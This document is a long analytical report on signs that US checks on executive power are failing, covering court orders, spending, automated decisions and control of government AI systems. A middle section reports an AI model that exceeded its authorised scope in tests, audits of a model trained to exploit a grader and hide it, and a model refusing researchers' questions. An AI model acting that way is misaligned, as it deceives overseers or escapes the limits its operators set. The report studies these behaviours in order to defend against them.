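Counts from 2026 are narrower but more damning. In January, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders in 74 cases that he said the immigration agency ICE had violated that month. Schiltz is a conservative appointed by George W. Bush. In most of the cases, a judge had ordered the agency to release a detainee or give them a hearing. In New Jersey, the Justice Department admitted to just over 50 violations in about 550 immigration cases.

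The administration has usually complied with court rulings in the most prominent cases. It withdrew the National Guard from three cities after the Supreme Court ruled against it. When the court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, the government stopped collecting them and imposed new ones under another law. A president may think it too risky to openly defy the Supreme Court, but take a district judge's order about one detainee much less seriously. The courts can still stop a national policy, but they protect individuals less reliably, which matters because a party that wanted to intimidate its opponents would target them one at a time.

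### Whether Congress controls the money

Congress decides what the government may spend, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 bars a president from simply refusing to spend it. He can ask Congress to cancel funding and may withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office found at least four violations of this law, including the withholding of money for electric-car chargers, libraries and Head Start, a programme for poor children.

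The administration also found a way around the 45-day limit. In late August 2025, it asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days ended, so the administration could withhold it until then without a vote. In September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep frozen about $4 billion that Congress had voted to spend. The Court reasoned that the aid groups that had sued probably had no right to enforce the 1974 law.

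Cutting off money is not a complete check either. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the administration used about $8 billion from a military research budget to pay the armed forces, although Congress had not approved their pay. Few legislators in either party objected, because nobody wanted soldiers to go unpaid. But this set a troubling precedent, since an army's pay is the most important thing a legislature can withhold from a president who refuses to leave.

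From January 2027, the new Democratic majorities can refuse to fund the president's plans, hold hearings and demand documents. They can't easily force him to act, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. On the early counts, that would need 13 Republican senators and 32 Republican House members. The House can impeach him by a simple majority, but removing him would also take 13 Republican senators.

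Congress also needs to know what agencies are doing, and inspectors general supply much of that information. Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email in January 2025, four days after taking office. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Ronald Reagan had dismissed every inspector general when he took office in 1981, although he later rehired some. In September 2025, District Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

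### Automated decisions and slow reviews

When Schiltz listed ICE's violations, he complained that the government had sent thousands of agents to Minnesota without planning for the hundreds of lawsuits that were sure to follow. A government that automated the decisions now made by human agents could create many more cases than any court could hear.

Suppose an agency's software stops 100,000 people's benefits overnight, and 5,000 of them appeal. If 20 officials each decide ten appeals a week, they need 25 weeks to finish. The other 95,000 people never get a review. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025, a judge who finds a policy unlawful can usually protect only the people who sued, unless the case is a class action. So even a victory in court might leave most of the 95,000 without their benefits.

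Software could wrongly flag more voters than officials have time to check before an election. In Georgia, an election board member used fraud-finding software to challenge dozens of ballots and said that four of the voters were dead, but all four were alive. Four such errors are easy to correct, but a database match that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of California's roughly 23 million registered voters would flag about 23,000 people. If an official needs half an hour to check each name, California's list of 20,000 voters would take 10,000 hours, or five weeks for 50 people. The Justice Department brought its case less than three weeks before the vote.

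How people are treated while they wait for a ruling therefore often matters more than who wins. A judge had scheduled a hearing on the California list for 13 November, ten days after the election. The Justice Department said it dropped the case because officials would by then have mixed the disputed ballots with everyone else's, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses*. The delay protected voters because California counts a ballot unless somebody proves it invalid. If the state had set the ballots aside until voters proved their citizenship, the same delay could have left thousands of citizens' votes uncounted.

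Automation could also make mistakes easier to correct. When 2,000 caseworkers each misread a rule, a court has to sort out 2,000 sets of decisions. If one program made the mistake, a judge could order the agency to fix the program and rerun every case overnight. Courts and legislators could use AI to find patterns in thousands of complaints. But this works only if courts and legislators can obtain the records and the agency carries out the order.

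### Signs that these checks are failing

*A governing party rewrites the electoral rules alone and gains from every change.* The electoral law, the district maps and the gap between votes and seats are public. A large gap proves little on its own. In 2024, Britain's Labour Party won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote, under rules that long predated it. Governments also have to redraw districts when people move. The signal is weaker if an independent commission draws the map or the opposition supports the changes, and weaker still if the ruling party then loses seats under the new rules.

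*Shortly before an election, the central government sends local officials lists of voters to remove.* Lawsuits, letters to election offices and statements by state officials usually reveal this. The government may be looking for real errors, since people die, move and sometimes register when they aren't allowed to. Honest checking normally happens well before the vote, gives each person notice and corrects mistakes. A published error rate is good evidence that the checking is honest, provided officials stop using a list once they learn it is mostly wrong.

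*Officials of the losing party refuse to certify a clear result.* Election boards generally vote in public, and courts publish challenges to their decisions. Recounts and lawsuits are normal in a close race. A refusal is a stronger warning sign when the margin is wide and the officials offer no evidence, or when the national leader has told them to refuse. Unanimous votes to certify by boards with members from both parties, like Michigan's, are strong evidence that officials still accept clear results.

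*Judges keep finding that agencies have ignored their orders.* Court records contain these findings, but an observer also needs to know how many orders agencies obeyed. Some violations happen because overworked government lawyers miss deadlines or because orders are unclear. Deliberate disobedience is more likely if the violations continue after a judge has complained, or if they mainly affect the government's critics. It is less likely if agencies correct violations quickly and the officials responsible are penalized.

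*The government spends money that the legislature refused, or withholds money that it approved.* Auditors' reports, budget documents and lawsuits by the intended recipients can show both. Every government delays some payments because a project isn't ready or a contractor may be cheating. The signal is much stronger if the money pays for armed forces or police during a dispute with the legislature, and weaker if the government releases withheld money after auditors object.

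*Automated decisions take effect before anyone can challenge them.* Regulations usually state how much notice people get, and agencies often publish how many appeals they receive and how long these take. Speed is most dangerous when the decision takes away a vote, an income or a licence. It can be harmless or even welcome, as when software approves a pension in a day instead of a month. If nothing changes until a person has heard the appeal, and many appeals succeed, the appeals process is probably still working.

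## Who controls the government's AI systems

People who lose a benefit or a vote to an automated decision may wait months for an appeal. When the decision carries out an unlawful order, the AI system could have prevented the loss by refusing. Whether it refuses depends on choices that its developer, its supplier and the agency using it make beforehand.

### Five layers of control

Developers and customers have five ways to influence which orders an AI system obeys. In *training*, the developer repeatedly adjusts a model until it tends to respond as the developer wants, including by refusing some requests. A *model specification* is a document the developer publishes on how its AI systems should behave. It affects the model only through training, but outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with it. The *contract* limits what a customer may do with the model. *Operator instructions* are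 the standing orders an agency writes for its own copy of the model, and *access rights* determine who can change those orders or connect the system to a database.

Suppose a minister wants the benefits agency's AI system to stop payments to everyone who signed a petition against the government. No law allows this, but each layer could stop the request or let it through.

| Layer | Who holds it | What would stop the request | What would let it through |
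|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The model refuses to punish people for their politics | The model does whatever its operator asks |
| Model specification | The developer | Outsiders see the model break its published rules, and the developer retrains it | The published rules don't cover the government's version |
| Contract | The supplier and the agency | The supplier forbids political targeting and can end the service | The agency may use the model for anything it considers lawful |
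| Operator instructions | The agency | The instructions forbid using political data | The minister's staff delete that line |
| Access rights | The agency | Nobody can connect the petition to the benefits records | An official connects them |

A minister can also hide his purpose. If his staff give the system a list of claimants and ask it to look for missing documents, even a carefully trained model may not detect that everyone on the list signed the petition. Restricting access to records then protects the signers better than training does, because the staff can make the list only if they can combine the claimant records with the petition signatures.

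If each layer had an independent 60% chance of stopping the request, it would get through all five about 1% of the time. A request from a minister who controls the contract terms, the instructions and the access rights would have only two layers left to pass, so it would succeed 16% of the time. In practice the layers are less independent, since the same company usually writes the specification and trains the model. A government that trained its own model, or retrained one that a developer had published for anyone to download, would control all five layers.

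### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought in public over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Pete Hegseth told the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

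The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government normally reserves the supply chain risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

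Anthropic held that Claude is not ready to be used safely in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The department's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked those questions to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch".

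Some of the department's evidence was weaker than it first appeared. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, at one agency, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Anthropic later resolved such refusals, but a commander could reasonably worry about a refusal during an operation.

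### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two laws, and different courts review them. One, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In March 2026, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under this law, and on 27 August she set it aside. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called this "unlawful retaliation".

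The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. declined to suspend the designation under this law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military AI during the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

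On 25 September, the same court upheld that designation by 2–1. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, held that the department did not need to show bad motive. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the department can't keep using old versions forever, so the company's training decisions could limit what the military can do. The two judges concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

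Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and thought it covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not honest restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The dispute was still open at the end of 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former security officials supported the request in a brief. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and called the stated reasons a pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal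 AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Until then, Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under FASCSA. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

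### Should a company be able to limit an elected government?

One objection to letting Anthropic limit how the military uses its software is that Americans can vote out a president but not the company's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier of software that the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses.

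The objection also applies outside weapons. A new government might win an election on a promise to tighten border controls, only for its main AI supplier to forbid border agencies to use its model. The supplier would then be obstructing a policy that voters chose, like the regional director who quietly blocks a lawful policy. Few companies make the most capable models, so the government might have no good substitute. Private limits can also disappear when a company changes owners or needs a contract, so even people who like Anthropic's two limits have reason not to rely on the company to keep them.

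How much the limits hinder the military is disputed. On CNBC in November, Michael said Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court described only the two narrower prohibitions. If Michael is right, the terms would interfere with much of what a defence department does. But the terms cannot have ruled out all military work, because the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

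A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can keep elected officials in charge of policy by buying from someone else. It doesn't also need to stop contractors from using the supplier's software for unrelated work. Allowing "any lawful use" is also a problem, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and courts can take more than a year to correct them, as they did over the Los Angeles troop deployment.

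Congress could answer most of the objection by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would then bind every supplier, and voters could change them. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal is a weak and undemocratic check, but punishing the company removes that check without replacing it.

The dispute is moderate evidence that the administration will punish a supplier that limits it. A department worried only about reliable software had little reason to object to contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. But the dispute does not show that anyone planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and any military would want to know that its software will work in a war. Anthropic also survived, and its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, though a smaller company might have given in.

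### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

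The one-page Accord has four parts, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies agree to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check these controls, and an independent board committee oversees both. No court can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

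After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord would have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. These measures could catch a model that breaks into other people's computers, but none of the accord's four parts limits what the government itself may order a model to do.

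On 4 October, Trump asked a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The article also lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

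The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to report. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of AI risk that covers "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. But they warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

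Such a group makes sense because the government needs to hear quickly when an AI system breaks into a bank or a power grid, and no single agency covers every danger. But Michael wrote the main case against Anthropic, and he is now designing the system through which Anthropic and its competitors will report their failures. Kupor oversees the job category that made 8,000 officials easier to dismiss. Even if both men act in good faith, the arrangement is weak because companies may hesitate to report a failure to an official who could use it against them.

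The White House has published few details about the Force, so most of what outsiders know about its membership and charter comes from press reports. "Model control" could mean developers' control over their models or the government's control over developers. It is also unclear whether reporting will become a legal duty, whether the public will see the February report, and whether the Force will continue afterwards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress never authorised the strategy.

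### Who gets the strongest systems, and how well they obey

OpenAI has restricted its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for safety reasons. On 1 September 2026, it said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

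This access is exclusive for the same good reason as Anthropic's early limits on Mythos, and OpenAI says it plans to widen it. But if the executive had the full version and Congress, the courts and the opposition did not, the executive could search their computers for weaknesses that they would be less able to find themselves. Giving the security staff of all these bodies supervised access would reduce that danger without releasing the model to everyone.

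OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By late November the company had released a later version, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

The episode suggests that developers may not be able to make a very capable model do exactly what they want. A usurper therefore couldn't count on the model to obey, but safeguards would be unreliable too, since a model that exceeds its instructions might also ignore an instruction to refuse unlawful orders. OpenAI found the problem before release, so tests can catch some failures, but a government in a hurry might still accept a model that its developer considers unready.

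### What audits can detect

Disobedience is easier to find than a secret loyalty, which a model may show only in rare circumstances. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in an automated grader to get high marks, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

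Researchers have since tried to automate such investigations. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, reports that an AI investigator solved a version of the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and 42% of the time when the researchers combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Success varied greatly with how the models had been trained, and some tools that worked well alone were much less useful to an AI investigator.

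An audit that finds a hidden loyalty can therefore be strong evidence, but one that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe from one. In all three projects, researchers planted the behaviour themselves and knew there was something to find. Ordinary testing can also easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including one. Auditors do better when they can see the model's internals and training records, and they need to test the version the government uses.

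An audit at delivery also can't reveal what an agency does with the model later. If a ruling party uses the operator instructions to make the model obey it, only someone with continuing access to those instructions could detect this.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They want to avoid "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users and obey the law only when it suited those users. The idea works well in the petition example, because punishing the signers is plainly illegal. It would have worked badly in the Los Angeles case, where the legality of the order was disputed. A system could wait for a court to rule whenever the harm would be hard to undo, but opponents could then block lawful policies by filing lawsuits.

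Law-following AI would not have stopped Fidesz from passing its electoral law, because the party had the votes to pass it legally. But it could offer a compromise in disputes like Anthropic's. The government could use the model for anything lawful, and the public would have some protection because the model would refuse to commit crimes. The two sides would still have to agree on who decides what is lawful. A court or an independent legal office would be better suited to this than the department or the supplier.

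*Several suppliers.* Buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought proposes, makes it less likely that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could control a whole army. It is less useful against the government itself, which needs only one willing supplier. If five suppliers each have an independent 70% chance of refusing to help monitor the opposition, there is an 83% chance that at least one agrees. The September ruling could make suppliers less likely to refuse, since any safeguard the department dislikes could now lead to a designation, according to the former security officials. Buying from several companies therefore works best with a legal minimum that all of them must meet.

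*Distributed command.* A rule requiring two people to approve each use of force, or each change to an agency's instructions, would have stopped the minister's staff from quietly deleting the ban on political data. The rule fails if the leader appoints both people, so at least one should answer to another institution. The rule could let engineers make urgent repairs that expire after a day unless the second person approves them.

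The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids most federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election, although it doesn't cover the president. A similar rule for government AI could ban campaign work, voter targeting and political slant in official chatbots. America.gov would be a good test of such a rule. On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to give people access to federal services through this website and its AI chatbot. If someone asks who cut their pension, the chatbot could give a neutral answer or a party message.

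According to Crowell & Moring, the programme requires zero data retention. This protects users' privacy but could leave inspectors with fewer records of slanted answers. Independent testers could compensate by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and publishing its replies. A ban on partisan uses would be harder to enforce when the purpose is hidden, as in a fraud check that covers only opposition districts.

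*Model specifications.* In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It also asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have usually needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI rules out using its models to persecute people, carry out mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic processes.

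These commitments address the right danger, but the firmest ones apply to extreme cases. A party that tilts elections over ten years may never make a request that looks like a seizure of power. Claude is supposed to judge the legitimacy of power by whether the process is fair and whether the powerful remain accountable and act openly. Reasonable people would disagree about how to apply those tests to a new district map. Anthropic also notes that its constitution for Claude doesn't cover some of its specialised models, so a government version may not follow it.

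None of the five would be enough alone. The most useful combination would be a law that sets a minimum list of requests every supplier's systems must refuse, together with records of the instructions given to those systems that someone outside the executive can read. Congress would have to pass the law, and a president who wanted obedient systems could veto it.

### Signs that one group controls the AI

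*The government punishes a supplier for refusing particular uses.* Court records, procurement notices and company filings show what the government did and what reasons it gave. The supplier may be unreliable, and a government is entitled to stop buying from it. The signal is stronger if officials also target the supplier's other customers, or announce the penalty before assessing the risk. It is weaker if the government obeys rulings against it and its other suppliers openly keep similar limits on use.

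*A special government version has no published rules.* Developers' specifications usually state which models they cover, and contracts or test reports may describe the models they don't. Some differences are reasonable, because a model that refuses to discuss weapons is little use to an army. The signal is weaker if independent testers with security clearance can examine the version agencies use and they report to the legislature that it refuses unlawful orders.

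*The executive gets the strongest AI and keeps it from other branches.* Developers often announce who can use a restricted model, and legislators can say whether their staff have access. A model may be restricted because it is dangerous, as with Astra. The signal is weaker if the developer publishes its criteria for access, gives access to the security staff of courts and legislatures, and widens access as the danger falls. It is stronger if officials choose the users and favour the ruling party's allies.

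*The same few appointees buy AI, oversee its makers and investigate them.* Charters, official biographies and meeting records show who holds these jobs. The overlap may be innocent, since a small team may be the quickest way to deal with a new danger and few officials know the subject well. Signs that it is innocent include published findings, auditors whom the executive can't dismiss, and investigations that reach the government's allies as well as its critics.

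## How to weigh the signals together

An observer usually sees several signals at once, some worrying and some reassuring, and most have an innocent explanation. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them together. The observer starts from the base rate of takeovers, adjusts it for the strength of each signal, corrects for signals that overlap, and then looks for contrary evidence. This works better than counting the worrying signals, which exaggerates the danger because takeovers are rare and ordinary governments do many of the same things.

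### The calculation

The calculation uses odds. A probability of 2% means 2 chances for and 98 against, or odds of 1 to 49. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the signal is if a takeover is under way as it is if not. Suppose 60 of every 100 governments attempting a takeover dismiss the army's top lawyers, compared with 20 of every 100 other governments. The ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

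All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 3 | 27 to 49 | About 36% |
| The same signals, partly overlapping (ratios of 3, 1.5 and 1.5) | 6.75 to 49 | About 12% |
| The same signals with one shared cause, counted once | 3 to 49 | About 6% |
| Three independent signals, then a lost election that the government accepts (ratio of one fifth) | 5.4 to 49 | About 10% |

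Nobody has measured these ratios, so observers have to estimate them. If each of the three independent signals had a ratio of 2, the result would be 14%, but with a ratio of 4 it would be 57%. Observers should therefore report a range. The method is still useful because two people who disagree about the result can find out which ratio they disagree about.

To check for overlap, an observer can assume that no takeover is under way and ask whether the first signal would still make the second more likely. A president who only wants firmer control of the executive branch might replace military lawyers, make officials easier to dismiss and demand AI without restrictions. Once the first of these has happened, the other two are less surprising, so they should get lower ratios.

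Democracy indices overlap even more. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) reports that several of them fell in 2025. International IDEA, a Stockholm-based intergovernmental institute, found American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years, according to WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026). These organisations all rated the same year's events, so their ratings add little evidence beyond the events themselves.

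Evidence against a takeover attempt includes expected events that did not happen. In the example of the army lawyers, 40 of 100 governments attempting a takeover leave the lawyers alone, compared with 80 of 100 other governments, so leaving them alone has a ratio of one half. Such evidence is easy to overlook because news reports rarely mention that a general kept his job. It helps to list what a takeover attempt would probably have produced by now before checking whether each item happened.

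### Strong signals and early signals

These ratios are also illustrative, and they assume that the observer has already looked for an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Ratio | When it tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| The government refuses to obey a final court ruling | 20 | Late |
| Auditors target opposition donors more than similar people | 5 | Midway, once researchers have the data |
| Appointees switch off the log of changes to an AI system's instructions | 4 | Early |
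| The leader dismisses military lawyers after unwelcome advice | 3 | Early |
| The government punishes an AI supplier for refusing certain uses | 2 | Early |
| An agency buys AI to save money | 1 | Early |

Refusing to obey a final ruling is a strong signal because a law-abiding government has other options, such as asking the legislature to change the law. Even so, a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a 2% estimate only to 29%, or a 5% estimate to 51%. Violations of lower courts' orders are more often innocent, so their ratio is much lower.

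Buying AI for efficiency has a ratio of about 1 because governments of every kind do it. It leaves the estimate where it was.

The strongest signals tend to come when little time is left to act on them. By the time a government defies its highest court, it may already have replaced the officials who would have enforced the ruling. Early signals are weaker, but they can be easy to act on. For example, a legislature can order an agency to turn its logs back on without having to prove that anyone was planning a takeover.

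Forecasters disagree about how likely the strongest signal is in the United States. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts of whether the president or another executive official will direct law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order in 2027 or 2028. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance at 45%, while political scientists and three AI forecasting systems put it between 11% and 24%. The political scientists also thought that, if this happened, there was a 43% chance that nobody would carry out the court order before Inauguration Day 2029. Resistance to a ruling is weaker evidence of a takeover if officials later obey it.

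### How accurate early-warning models are

Statistical models can help set the starting probability. One of the best known is in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues. Using data from 1955 to 2003, it distinguished countries headed for civil war or a democratic reversal from those that stayed stable, two years ahead and with more than 80% accuracy. A country's type of regime was the best predictor.

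That accuracy is less impressive when the event is rare. Successful coups have happened in about 2% of country-years since 1950. Suppose a model catches 80% of coups and gives no warning in 80% of country-years without one. In 1,000 country-years, it would catch 16 of the 20 coups but raise 196 false alarms, so only 16 of its 212 warnings, or about 7.5%, would be right. Such a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it multiplies the odds of a coup by 4, which makes it useful evidence but far from proof.

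Models also tend to rely on conditions that change slowly. In 1990, the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole found that poverty and past coups make another coup more likely. A model built on those two factors will give a rich country with no past coups a low risk whatever its president does this year. It can identify vulnerable countries but is poor at predicting the year in which they will be in danger.

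People and AI systems can forecast specific events more flexibly. Bright Line Watch and Metaculus track events that would damage American democracy, such as prosecutions of the president's critics. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events on the list for 2025–26 had occurred, including all five that forecasters had considered most likely. However, most questions can be settled as "no" only when the period ends, so any false alarms won't show up until then.

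The results also included two events that forecasters had given chances of only 7% and 13%. One was a recently retired vice-admiral's campaign for Congress. The other was a contract worth more than $100 million that the Department of Homeland Security gave without competition to GEO Group, a private prison company, after the company donated $1 million to a political group linked to Trump. The timing does not prove that the donation bought the contract. Both events had already happened, but most forecasters missed them until AI systems pointed them out, which suggests that an observer should search public records before estimating what will happen next.

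According to Bright Line Watch, experts' past forecasts were too pessimistic, so it publishes forecasts adjusted for that record. Anyone using an expert survey to judge the risk should make a similar correction.

### Swapping the parties

Partisans often judge an act by who does it. An observer can test for this by describing the act without names, choosing a ratio, and then imagining that the other party did it. If the ratio changes, a fact other than party should explain the change.

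In 1957, for example, President Eisenhower took control of the Arkansas National Guard against the governor's wishes, and Trump did the same to California's Guard in 2025. Someone who rates the two acts differently could point out that Eisenhower was enforcing a court's desegregation order. That reason is legitimate because it would apply equally to a Democratic president, while simply trusting Eisenhower would not be a legitimate reason. An observer who can't find a legitimate reason, and who wavers between 6 for one party and 1.5 for the other, could use 3 for both, since it is half of 6 and twice 1.5.

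The test requires judging equal acts equally, whichever party commits them. The verdicts on the two parties can still differ, since one may have done more of the things on the list.

Many people would fail it. The table uses Pew Research Center (2026) data to show the percentage of each party's supporters who were confident before an election that it would be fair and accurate.

| | April 2020 (Trump in office) | August 2022 (Biden) | July 2024 (Biden) | July 2026 (Trump) |
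|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 46% | 47% | 55% |
| Democrats | 46% | 81% | 77% | 58% |

In the first three surveys, supporters of the party that held the White House were far more confident, but the gap almost disappeared in 2026. Bright Line Watch found a similar change in its own surveys and thinks one reason may be that Democrats were increasingly likely to win Congress. If so, people were partly rating their own side's prospects.

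Partisans also disagree about what counts as a safeguard. In a poll reported in NPR's *Americans are split on wanting the National Guard to monitor voting* (2026), about three in four Republicans supported having Guard troops monitor polling places, and three in four Democrats opposed it. The poll was taken under a Republican president, so a fair test would require asking the question again under a Democratic one.

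Redistricting comes closer to a real swap, because both parties tried to redraw districts between censuses. Among Democrats, 80% thought their state's legislative districts were fair where their own party had tried to redraw them, 68% where neither party had, and 33% where the other party had. Among Republicans, the figures were 86%, 76% and 48%. It is reasonable to object to a map that hurts your party, but it is much harder to explain why partisans considered districts fairer where their own side had tried to redraw them than where nobody had.

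Political scientists don't fully agree with either party. In a July 2026 Bright Line Watch survey, 81% of experts said elections were mostly or fully free of pervasive fraud, compared with 62% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans. Only 4% of experts thought district boundaries did not favour a party, compared with 13% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. The experts were closer to Democrats on both questions. That could reflect the evidence, their own politics or some of each, so the swap test applies to them too.

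### Mistaking news and threats for evidence

Ten articles about one incident should count as one signal. In October 2026, two marked border-protection vehicles parked outside a busy early-voting site in Leon County, Florida. The county's election supervisor was furious and reported them to the FBI, and many articles followed. The agents had stopped to try to vote, according to a ProPublica report carried in Salon's *“Chaos” in the air* (2026). The supervisor was right to ask, since the law keeps federal officers away from polling places, but an observer who counted each article as a separate signal would have grown more alarmed with every report of the same visit. It is better to trace every story back to a document, a witness or a count. Quiet changes deserve more weight than their coverage suggests, because an edit to an agency's AI instructions may produce no articles at all.

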